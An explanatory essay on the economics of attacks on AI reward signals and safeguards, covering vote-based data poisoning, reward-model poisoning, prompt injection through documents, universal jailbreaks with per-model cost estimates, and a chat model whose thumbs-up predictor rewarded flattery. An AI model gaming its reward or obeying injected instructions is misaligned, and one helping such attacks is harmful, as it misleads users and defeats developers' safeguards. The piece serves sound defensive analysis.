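# Cost-benefit limits on attacks against AI reward signals and safeguards

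## The claim that attackers stop when an exploit stops paying

Security economics is the study of how costs and incentives shape attacks on computer systems and the defences against them. One of its working premises, the rational-attacker assumption, is that attackers compare what a break-in will cost with what they expect to gain, and don't attack if the cost is higher.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Developers train, rank and police their AI systems with scores, ratings and automated verdicts, all of which people outside the company can tamper with. But nobody will tamper with a measure if doing so takes more effort than it is worth, which limits the damage outsiders can do.

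In its strongest form, the claim is that flaws can remain in a system unused, even if the developer doesn't know where they are, as long as the cost to break exceeds the attacker's gain for every would-be attacker. The cost to break is the full cost of finding and using one working attack, and the attacker's gain is what a successful attack is worth to the attacker, in money or its equivalent. Much physical security works this way (few front doors would stop a determined locksmith), and it would be odd if none of this applied to AI.

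### What outsiders can manipulate, and how they reach it

A developer cannot directly measure whether a model is helpful or safe, so it relies on an AI proxy, a measurable stand-in for those qualities. One common proxy is the score from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Another is user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. Both can serve as a reward signal, meaning the scores or feedback from which an AI system learns during training. A leaderboard, which ranks models by test results or visitors' votes, is a proxy for overall quality. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. One kind is a safety classifier, which classifies a model's inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. Another is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests.

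An external attacker is a person, group or automated agent outside the developer who manipulates a proxy for their own ends. The most direct way to manipulate a reward signal is to vote on the model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user with no special access can change a model's behaviour for everybody, using only prompts and the upvote and downvote buttons. The attack works because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. The attacker prompts the model to produce an answer containing the wanted falsehood and upvotes it, and later training on that feedback makes the falsehood persist in the model's answers. Hillel and colleagues used the method to insert invented facts, make the model more likely to write insecure code, and plant plausible but false financial news.

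Reward models are exposed in the same way, because the ratings used to train them typically come from ordinary users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes how a malicious user could teach a reward model to favour a political entity or an unscientific view, and language models tuned on its scores would then pick up the same bias. Its experiments used a very simple reward model and an open dataset of helpfulness ratings, so they are better evidence that such an attack is possible than that it works against a commercial system.

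False votes of this kind are a form of data poisoning, which means placing material where it will enter a model's training data in order to change the model's behaviour. An attacker can poison data without an account with the developer, because developers gather much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Leaderboards that rank models by popular vote are also open to false votes, though the people with the most obvious motive there are those with a model in the ranking.

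Other attacks target the finished system rather than its training data. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads documents and uses tools for a user. A document can contain both the information the user needs and instructions meant to redirect the assistant, so a harmless request exposes the system to whoever wrote the document. An attacker can also type in a jailbreak, which is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) grades the safeguards of different models by the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

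### Adversarial Goodhart

All these attacks exploit a general weakness of proxies, usually called Goodhart's law. A measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once someone puts pressure on it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. Selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. Extreme scores can occur where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. The regulator, the paper's term for whoever relies on the measure, can break the relationship by intervening. In the adversarial case, "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse".

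Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of how an outsider can exploit a regulator's metric. The metric is the true goal plus another factor, X, that also raises the score. The outsider sees the metric and favours items that score high on a measure of its own, which is its goal multiplied by X. Suppose the regulator is the developer, X is a confident tone that raters happen to reward, and the outsider wants a product recommended. The outsider puts out confident texts that praise the product. If X averages zero over all texts, the outsider's measure has no correlation with praise for the product, and nothing looks wrong. But the developer then creates a positive correlation by keeping only the high-scoring texts, which tend to be the confident ones.

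A model that games its own reward can produce a similar result without an outside attacker. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in live use, describes models built to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. The developers found these models unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to skip the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press it after a final, concrete answer, so the predictor gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. Users also pressed it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, so the predictor gave higher scores to flattery. The developers therefore used the scores only as one of several inputs for ranking candidate answers.

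The difference matters for any argument based on cost and benefit. With the thumbs-up predictor, the developer supplies the incentive and also pays for the search that exploits it. The model in training has no budget to exhaust and no better use for its effort, so rising costs would not make it stop. (Manheim and Garrabrant use a separate heading, "Cobra effects", for agents whose goals the regulator's own incentive has shaped. The name comes from the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.) An external attacker pays their own expenses and wants something outside the training run. One can try to estimate both those expenses and the value of what the attacker wants.

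### Where the assumption comes from

Computer security began with a slightly different comparison. In 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, described the "work factor", a principle borrowed from physical security. It compares the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing guesses at a terminal will probably give up, but a computer that tries a million a second will finish in under half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers, because attackers defeat many mechanisms by finding a mistake in how they were built, rather than by a systematic search whose length can be calculated. Nobody can say reliably how long finding a mistake will take, and the same difficulty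 affects every estimate of the work needed to find a jailbreak.

The idea of comparing an attack's cost with its gain came from the economics of crime. In 2003, Schechter and Smith's *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* calculated how secure a system must be to make theft unprofitable. It drew on the economist Gary Becker's model, in which the value of a crime to the criminal is its proceeds minus the punishment multiplied by the chance of conviction. The paper assumes that thieves "will not stage attacks that are expected to lead to their own financial loss", and the same sentence excludes "adversaries such as terrorists" from this assumption. Anyone who applies the assumption without that exclusion is claiming more than Schechter and Smith did.

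They attached a second condition that people also tend to drop. They were writing about packaged software, which many organisations install, so a thief who finds one flaw can rob many victims. The thief adds up what he could take from everyone who runs the same package, so an organisation may be at risk even if the break-in would cost more than he could take from it alone. A widely used AI model is a packaged system in this sense, and a universal jailbreak is a flaw that its finder can use repeatedly.

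CS 161's *Security Principles*, the textbook for a computer security course at Berkeley, gives a simpler rule, that there is no point in putting a $100 lock on a $1 item. It uses the example of safes, whose ratings in effect measure how long they take to break into. About $3,000 buys a safe that should resist common tools for 15 minutes, and upwards of $50,000 buys one that should resist tools, a cutting torch and a small quantity of explosives for an hour. A lecture slide from California State University, Northridge calls the rule the "Principle of Adequate Protection", states that protection should be consistent with the value of the thing protected, and adds that the value of data can be short-lived or highly unpredictable.

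This is advice to defenders about their own budgets, and it matches the rational-attacker assumption only when the owner and the thief value the item equally. That is true of a dollar coin but may not be true of a thumbs-up, which is worth almost nothing to the company that collects it and may be worth a good deal to someone who can use it to steer a model. Popa and Wagner (2020) allow for this in *Security Principles*, the slides for the same Berkeley course, where they say the cheap lock is fine unless the attacker can use the $1 item to get at something more important.

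Engineers still build defences on the assumption that attackers stop when an exploit stops paying, and they still exclude some attackers from it. *Security Without Detection* (2025) proposes a defence for small networked devices that forces an attacker to do computing work for repeated access. Even when computing, labour and bandwidth are cheap, the paper estimates the attacker's costs at more than 100 times the defender's. That ratio alone cannot show that an attack is unprofitable, because profit also depends on the target's value to the attacker. In this worst case, the paper claims deterrence only for attackers who value the target at less than $10,000. It excludes nation-states and any exploit that works at the first attempt.

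### Exceeding resources and exceeding the gain

The claim now has official backing for AI in particular. In June 2026 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails holds against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that no finite list of axioms can settle every mathematical question without contradicting itself. It doesn't help attackers find the prompts that defeat the guardrails, so security depends on how expensive the search is. Vassilev wants developers to hunt constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails in response, and prepare to recover quickly when an attack gets through. He said the aim is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and described an economic equilibrium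 in which trying to break the system is "financially prohibitive".

Majumdar and Chavan model the case that Vassilev's proof leaves open, in which the defender keeps updating. The defender first commits money to finding flaws and to repairing them after a break-in. The attacker sees this and decides how much effort to put into searching. If discovery and repair are fast enough relative to the exploit's value and the cost of searching, the attacker's best choice is not to search. This is the current formal version of the old claim that attackers stop when an exploit stops paying. However, even when the defender can deter all attacks, doing so may cost more than the losses it would prevent.

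Their attacker stops because the attack does not pay, whereas Vassilev's attacker, in the first of his two phrases, stops because the money has run out. Suppose a working attack on a safety classifier costs $50,000. A gang with $1 million that expects to make $20,000 from the attack can afford it but will not go ahead, because it would lose money. A student with $500 who could make $200,000 has good reason to go ahead but cannot pay for the attack. The student may find backers, though, since the attack would return four times its cost. Unprofitability does not deter attackers who are not seeking profit, so only the limit on their resources protects against them.

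News coverage blurs the difference between what attackers are willing to spend and what they are able to spend. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* paraphrases the aim as a cost above what attackers are "willing to spend", then in the next sentence quotes Vassilev on their resources. SoS-VO's *Schneider on Security*, which ranks threats largely by funding, talent and time, notes that motivation or passion can substitute for funding. A defender who hears that attacks on a system are "too expensive" should ask whether attackers lack the resources or would not consider the attack worth the expense.

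Even if the gain condition holds and every attacker is after money, it limits only how much attackers spend, not how much harm that spending does to others. Majumdar and Chavan use separate symbols for the attacker's benefit and the defender's loss, and nothing in their model ties the size of one to the size of the other. Someone who plants false financial news in a chatbot might make a few thousand dollars on a trade, while the people who believed the chatbot lose a hundred times as much. To derive a limit on damage from a limit on spending, one has to know how much harm an attacker can do with a sum that is still worth their while to spend.

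## Write down the inequality and see what it limits

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research wrote the rational-attacker assumption as a one-line condition for an attack to be worth making:

E(G) − C > 0

G is the attacker's gain, E(G) is its average over many attacks, and C is the cost of an attack.

Herley offered the condition as an alternative to the traditional threat model, in which the attacker keeps trying until something works, so the defender has to block every attack. That model may fit a bank facing one determined gang, but it cannot describe the whole Internet, which had two billion users when he wrote. Even with two million attackers, there would be a thousand users for each one, so most users will never be singled out.

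### What to count as cost and gain

Herley's C includes the costs of breaking in, finding victims, and turning access into money. For someone who breaks an AI model's safeguards, C would include the costs of finding a jailbreak, finding customers for what the model then produces, and taking their money without leaving a trail.

Finding victims can be the hardest part. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and that an attacker needs one success in 20 to cover costs. Herley calculates that the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. By his figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, even after decades of work and millions of cases. An attack can therefore be technically easy but unprofitable. Someone who knows how to hijack AI assistants, but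 not which ones have access to anything worth stealing, may waste most of their effort.

The gain has to be an average over every attack, including the failures. Suppose a group spends $300 on each attempt to get past a model's safeguards, and one attempt in 20 works and brings in $4,000. Twenty attempts cost $6,000, so the group loses $2,000 for every success, even though the successful attempt makes $3,700 when counted alone. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, write that an attack is worth making only if the probability of success is greater than the cost divided by the value of the target. This group would need to succeed more than 7.5% of the time, but it succeeds only 5% of the time.

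*TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation, does the same calculation for AI models. It finds the expected cost of one successful jailbreak by dividing the attacker's average spending on each harmful behaviour attempted by the success rate ($300 ÷ 0.05, or $6,000, for the group above). The paper measures spending in whatever unit of effort a test uses, so the result has to be converted to dollars before it can be compared with a gain in dollars. Its index of robustness is the cost of breaking a defended model divided by the cost of breaking the same model without the defence. A defence that scores 5 makes each success five times as expensive, but if the undefended model costs $1 to break, the new cost of $5 will deter hardly anyone.

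Herley notes that his condition "represents no constraint at all" if the cost is zero or the gain is infinite. The defender must then block every attack, which Vassilev's proof shows is impossible for AI guardrails.

Herley thought that neither extreme occurs in practice. No gain is infinite. If an attack cost nothing, people would run it against everybody all the time, and spam, for instance, would overwhelm all other Internet traffic. Even an automated attack has setup and infrastructure costs, and a script that finds dozens of victims today may not find dozens more tomorrow. These are good reasons to think that costs are above zero, but they could still be too low to protect anyone. To tell whether a cost is too low, we have to work out how much effort a given gain would justify.

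### The effort cap

Effort comes in units, such as hours of work or queries to a model, and each unit has a price, c. An attacker who buys e units spends c × e. Someone who is in it for the money will not spend more than the gain, G, so c × e is at most G. Dividing both sides by c gives the effort cap:

e ≤ G ÷ c

The cap is a high estimate because it assumes that the attack is certain to succeed and that effort is the only expense. If the attack works half the time, the expected gain and the cap both halve. If the attacker must first buy accounts or equipment, their cost is subtracted from G, leaving less to spend on effort.

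Herley's two exceptions appear in the formula, since the cap grows without limit as c approaches zero or G approaches infinity. But the cap can stop being useful long before then. If an attack is worth $10,000 and work costs $100 an hour, a rational attacker will buy at most 100 hours. At $1 an hour, a drop that automation could bring, the same attacker could buy up to 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

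The same cap appears in models of strategic classification, where people alter their data to get a better verdict from an algorithm. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) scores a rejection as −1 and an acceptance as 1, so a rejected person gains 2 from a change of verdict and will alter their data only if doing so costs less than that. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that the usual models also assume people know the classifier perfectly. Real people don't, and the paper cites evidence that some put effort into changing their data in the wrong direction. Attackers of AI systems will make similar mistakes. The cap therefore depends on the gain they expect, and an attacker who overestimates the gain can spend more than the attack is worth.

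### How damage grows with effort

An effort cap is measured in hours. To work out the damage from it, a developer needs a damage function, which gives the damage for each amount of effort. The table applies three such functions to the $10,000 attack. All the numbers are invented.

| How damage grows with effort | 100 hours (at $100 an hour) | 10,000 hours (at $1 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: $1,000 of damage for each hour | $100,000 | $10 million |
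| Saturating: 1 − exp(−e/50), as a share of the worst case | 86% | almost 100% |
| Threshold: nothing below 500 hours, everything above | none | all |

Damage from false votes on a chatbot's answers might grow linearly with effort, if each hour of voting misleads about the same number of users. Damage then rises a hundredfold when the price of effort falls to a hundredth of what it was. The cap works as people hope in this case, because doubling the price of effort halves the most damage an attacker can afford to do.

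The saturating function suits an attempt to plant one particular falsehood, because further work adds little once most of the model's answers repeat it. The fall in price hardly matters here, but only because the cap already gave little protection. At $100 an hour, the attacker could already do 86% of the possible damage.

A threshold better matches the search for a universal jailbreak, which does no harm until it succeeds, although a real search has no fixed length. With a threshold at 500 hours, the developer is completely safe as long as an hour costs more than $20, because $10,000 will not buy 500 hours. Below $20 it has no protection. The price could fall from $100 to $21 without changing the damage, so a developer that judged its safety from past losses would have no warning that a further $2 fall would remove its protection.

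By itself, a cap of 100 hours on effort is compatible with no damage and with nearly all the damage that is possible. It limits damage only when combined with a claim about how damage grows with effort. If D(e) is the most damage that anyone can do with e units of effort, a profit-seeking attacker can do at most D(G ÷ c). An overestimate of D still gives a valid limit. But an argument that attacks on a model are harmless because they are unprofitable is incomplete unless it also includes a claim about D.

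The cap applies to each attacker separately, which matters most when an attack takes a minimum number of hours to succeed. At $100 an hour, an attacker who expects to make $10,000 can afford 100 hours. Six such attackers can afford 600 hours, so if they share what they find, they can pass a 500-hour threshold that none of them could afford to reach alone.

However, most attackers will stop well short of the cap. Guo and colleagues observe that extra spending raises both the attacker's chance of success and the chance needed to break even, so the decision to continue depends on how much each additional dollar improves the chance of success. Suppose that the attacker's own chance of collecting the $10,000 follows the saturating curve, 1 − exp(−e/50). At $100 an hour, the attacker profits most by stopping after about 35 hours, because another hour would add less than $100 to the expected gain.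 At $1 an hour, the most profitable stopping point is about 265 hours. The lower hourly cost raises the cap a hundredfold but the most profitable effort less than eightfold, and an attacker who stops at 265 hours never reaches a threshold at 500.

A developer can use this tighter limit only if it knows the attacker's success curve, whereas the cap required only a gain and a price. The exponential shape is also chosen for convenience. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) models an attack's chance of success as falling exponentially as defenders spend more, and describes such functions as common in security economics. The paper makes its assumptions about these curves to keep the mathematics manageable, so they are not evidence about how quickly people find jailbreaks.

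### A limit from the total gain

There is another way to limit the damage, which does not require knowing how many hours an attacker will buy. It uses the loss ratio, which is the loss to the defender and third parties divided by the attacker's gain. The loss from any one attack is its gain multiplied by its loss ratio. Suppose that no attack has a loss ratio above R, and that all attackers together can gain no more than T. Adding up the attacks gives

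total loss ≤ R × T

If all profitable attacks on a model would together bring in $2 million a year, and no attack costs its victims more than $100 for each dollar the attacker gains, the damage cannot exceed $200 million a year.

The price of effort does not appear in this formula, so the limit still holds when attacks become cheaper, though losses may rise towards it. Guo and colleagues expect AI to let attackers go after systems that were previously too expensive to compromise, and each such attack brings the actual loss closer to the limit. T must therefore include gains that nobody can profitably pursue at today's prices.

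The limit needs two premises: a ceiling on the loss ratio and a ceiling on the total gain. Neither follows from the rational-attacker assumption.

Modellers often set the loss ratio to 1. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. They say this is for simplicity, just after noting that a $1 million theft might damage a company's reputation and cost it far more in market value and future revenue. *Security Attacks on Smart Grid Scheduling and Their Defences* (2018) also sets the attacker's benefit equal to the defender's loss, to make its game easier to analyse, and separately assumes that the attacker spends no more than the expected gain. Under both assumptions, a limit on gain is also a limit on loss, but only because the model equates the two.

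*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) makes a looser assumption. It acknowledges that gains and losses generally differ, and proposes that the attacker's payoff is a multiple of the defender's loss plus a constant. If the constant is zero, this is a fixed loss ratio of any size. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) casts more doubt on linking the two at all. It argues that victims lose reputation and working time as well as money, and that these losses can't be directly equated with the attacker's benefit. Lost reputation and working time still have to be included in the loss ratio somehow, and leaving them out makes R too low.

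Even a carefully measured ratio may be the wrong one to use if it is an average. Suppose 100 attackers gain $1,000 each. In 99 cases the victims lose twice the attacker's gain, and in one case they lose 10,000 times the gain. Someone who had seen only the 99 cases would predict a total loss of $200,000, but the actual total is about $10.2 million, nearly all of it from the one attack they had not seen. R has to be high enough to cover the worst attack, or at least the average has to include such attacks in the right proportion.

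A ceiling on the loss ratio also limits how damage can grow with effort. In the linear example, each hour did $1,000 of damage and the attacker's gain was $10,000. If R is 100, that attacker can do at most $1 million of damage, so the damage must stop growing after 1,000 hours, even though the attacker can afford 10,000 hours at $1 each. Either something in the world stops the damage there or R is not really 100, and we can't tell which from the algebra alone.

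T covers everything that anyone could make by attacking the system, including by methods that nobody has tried yet, so adding up past thefts gives only a lower bound on T. T also has to be a limit on money or on things with a price. A vandal who causes a loss but gains nothing has no defined loss ratio, because the ratio would divide by a gain of zero, so the formula leaves out the vandal's damage. An attempt to make money that fails after doing some damage would also be left out, unless one counts its expected gain, averaged over successes and failures as in Herley's condition.

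### What a reusable exploit is worth

The calculations so far treat the attacker's gain as a single sum, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can use it repeatedly, so its value depends on how long it lasts. Schechter and Smith analyzed this for "serial" thieves, who use a secret flaw to rob one victim after another. Each theft brings in loot if it succeeds, but the thief risks being punished and also risks someone discovering the flaw and fixing it, which ends the thief's income.

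Call the expected profit from one use a. It equals the probability of success multiplied by the loot, minus the expected punishment (the punishment multiplied by the probability of conviction). Call the probability that a use exposes the flaw d. The thief is sure of a first use, has a probability of 1 − d of being able to make a second, (1 − d)² of making a third, and so on. The total value is therefore

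a + a(1 − d) + a(1 − d)² + …

which adds up to a ÷ d. In words, the exploit is worth the expected profit from one use divided by the probability that a use exposes it.

Suppose that the finder of a universal jailbreak can make $500 each time it works, and that it works 80% of the time. The expected punishment is $50 a use, which might be a 1% chance of a $5,000 fine. Each use has a 5% chance of alerting the developer, which then fixes the flaw. The jailbreak is worth

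(0.8 × $500 − $50) ÷ 0.05 = $7,000

An attacker who knew these numbers would pay up to $7,000 to find or buy the jailbreak. They would not take on the hardest cases in *AI Security Leaderboard*, where the researchers found no universal jailbreak and estimated with 95% confidence that finding one, if it exists, would cost at least $14,200. But that conclusion depends heavily on the 5% chance that each use alerts the developer. If that chance were 2%, the same jailbreak would be worth $17,500.

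Doubling the chance of detection to 10% would halve the value, to $3,500. Schechter and Smith most wanted defenders to notice this result, because better detection requires no convictions and no ability to stop an attack that nobody has seen before. Doubling the expected punishment to $100 would reduce the value only to $6,000. Halving the success rate to 40% would reduce it to $3,000, a fall of more than half, because the attacker would still face the same punishment for half the income. Schechter and Smith assume that a convicted thief's methods become known, so the probability of conviction can never be higher than the probability of detection.

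### Why the gain must include every deployment

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of identical victims. With only n victims, the series stops after n terms, and the value in this example becomes $7,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). A victim that considers only itself would use n = 1 and get $350, which underestimates the attack's value when there are other victims.

Suppose that many companies run assistants built on the same AI model, that an attacker can rob each company once, and that finding a jailbreak that works on the model costs $5,000. Each company calculates that an attacker could expect to make $350 from it, and concludes that it is safe because nobody would spend $5,000 to make $350. If there are 20 companies, they are right, since the jailbreak is worth about $4,490 in total. If there are 40, it is worth about $6,100, and all of them are at risk, even though the first 20 have not changed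 their systems. The inequality should therefore use the attacker's total expected gain from every deployment that shares the flaw.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) has a simpler formula with the same feature. The value of an attack is the profit per exploit multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. According to the paper, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software and rarely target programs with only a few users. An obscure AI model may go unattacked for the same reason, even if its safeguards are weak, but will lose that protection if it becomes popular.

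When targets differ, the thief can also choose the order in which to rob them. Schechter and Smith show that the thief goes on to another victim as long as the expected loot from that victim exceeds the expected punishment. The cost of finding the flaw no longer matters, because the thief has already paid it. A small company that would never have justified that cost by itself can therefore still be worth robbing after a richer one. Its best hope is to come late in the order, since someone may discover the flaw before the thief gets that far.

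Companies that share a flaw can all benefit when one of them detects an attack. If that company reports the attack and the developer fixes the flaw, the thief loses the income from attacking the other companies too. Schechter and Smith therefore argue that organisations known for sharing information make less attractive targets. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every customer at once, but companies that run their own copies stay exposed until they update them. Schechter and Smith leave the chance of detection out of their calculation for "parallel" thieves, who automate the attack and hit many targets at the same time, because they assume that any fix will arrive too late.

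## Estimate what an attack costs

The jailbreak in the earlier example was worth $7,000 to its finder, so the model is safe from a profit-seeking attacker only if finding a jailbreak costs more than that. Researchers have measured the cost in dollars, hours of expert work and computing operations. The rewards developers have offered for jailbreaks are also a kind of price. These measures can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same model, mostly because each leaves out something an attacker would have to pay for or could get for free.

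### The cost in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, published the most direct estimates in July 2026. It ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a total of several hundred thousand prompts. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

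The researchers built the attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced tester had assembled by hand. To save money, they tested each attack on eight requests per domain, then tried the more promising ones on another 24, and used the full set of 72 only for those that still succeeded at least half the time.

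The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dividing the money spent by the number found gives an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. For Grok in the cyber domain alone, the average was $24. Neither the random nor the hand-built attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. (The announcement describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the full report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, lists no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.)

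An average of this kind suits someone who wants many jailbreaks. Most attackers need only one, but they have to be sure that it works reliably, and ten versions of the same trick are hardly better than one. The full report therefore includes a second estimate, which is roughly

cost ≈ price of one attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts spent on each attack

The middle term is higher if the working jailbreaks closely resemble each other. The last term depends on how the attacker tests attacks. An attacker who tries each attack on eight requests, and gives the full test of about 100 requests only to those that pass, uses fewer requests than one who gives every attack the full test.

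| Domain | Grok 4.5, thrifty | Grok 4.5, full tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro, thrifty | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain is therefore $24, $206 or $954, depending on the method. The ranking of Grok's domains also depends on the method, since cyber is the cheapest to break by the simple average but the most expensive of the four breakable domains in the table. But Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by every method, so the figures are more reliable for comparing models than for deciding whether an attack pays. They are still precise enough for that decision when the gain is far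 from the cost. For example, a jailbreak worth $7,000 would be worth finding at any of the three prices.

The $14,200, by contrast, is FAR.AI's estimate of the least an attacker would probably have to spend, calculated from a search that found no jailbreak. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, since a rate that high would produce 1,000 failures in a row about 5% of the time. More failed attempts would have raised the estimate. It also applies only to this kind of search, and leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which FAR.AI describes as powerful but often more complex and expensive. An attacker who used them might pay much more or much less than $14,200.

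Scoring errors also weaken the result for biology. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. Human experts checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the judge had missed 24% of the successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% in biology, below the 75% required. The misses are probably not that uniform, because the same procedure found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, these tests don't show that Grok 4.5 is hard to break in biology. The results for the two strongest models are more reliable, since the experts found no successful attacks among the 200 sampled answers from two earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models.

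These estimates cover only the fees for using the models. They exclude the cost of building the toolkit and of replacing accounts that a developer shuts down. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures assume an attacker who already has its tools, and that they are not market prices. The judge checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of these jailbreaks may be worth less than they appear.

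The headline figures, however, are for an attacker who makes little effort. About one in 16 random attacks on Grok was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three in four of the attacks the experienced tester built. For Gemini, the proportion rose from one in 56 to almost half. The tester had not tailored the attacks to either model. Expertise therefore reduces the number of attempts needed but adds the cost of the expert.

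### The cost in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer biological misuse requests and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. At $100 an hour, the labor cost rose from about $17 to about $700. Breaking the second model would still have been worthwhile for someone who expected to make $7,000 from it.

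Part of the difference between the two times arises because the experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public but had to develop a new one for the second. If someone published the new attack, other people could break the second model in less than seven hours, at least until the developer fixed the flaw. An estimate of the cost to break a model should state whether it assumes that the attacker has to develop a new attack.

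The expert time an attack takes also depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A developer that quotes only the biology figure may be describing its best-defended domain.

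The institute found little sign that more capable models are harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the improvement in robustness to companies' investment in safeguards, so one can't estimate the cost of breaking a new model from its scores on capability tests.

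Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". It measures how long one skilled team took, which depends partly on luck, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The seven-hour figure is also from 2025. In its 2026 report, FAR.AI describes the safeguards on the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models as much more robust than those of their predecessors. This suggests that attacks take longer today, but not that the models are unbreakable. By December 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, using experts who invent new attacks when the known ones fail, which FAR.AI's search could not do.

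### Success rates and the work factor

Many safety tests don't report what an attack costs. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker to compare newer models than those in FAR.AI's first tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These rates don't distinguish a model that fails on the first attack from one that fails on the fifteenth.

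*Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much effort to break. Suppose each attempt uses $20 of the attacker's time and the article is worth $100. The attacker would make $80 from the first model but lose $100 on the second, a difference the success rate doesn't show.

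The paper's solution is to apply Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor to language models. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of computer arithmetic. Running a language model once takes about

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads and writes. The researchers add up the operations for the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the model that judges the answers. They then plot the share of requests that have succeeded against the average number of operations spent. The main result is the number of operations at which half the requests have succeeded, or infinity if the attack never gets that far within its budget.

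One attempt takes about 36 trillion operations for the simplest attack in the study and about 245 trillion for the most demanding, assuming the paper's typical text lengths and a target and a judge of 8 billion parameters each. Two attacks with the same success rate after ten attempts can therefore differ almost sevenfold in the computing they need. The judge accounts for nearly nine tenths of the simplest attack's operations, so an attacker who read the answers personally would avoid most of the computing but need more time.

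Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten openly available models and found that the cost of breaking a single model varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Additional training sometimes made a model cheaper to break. A model trained specifically for safety cost more to break overall, but it stayed cheap to break in some categories. Larger models resisted the most demanding attack better but did little better against the simplest one, which an attacker with limited money would try first. Attackers could also reduce the cost of the most demanding attack by preparing it on one model and using it on another.

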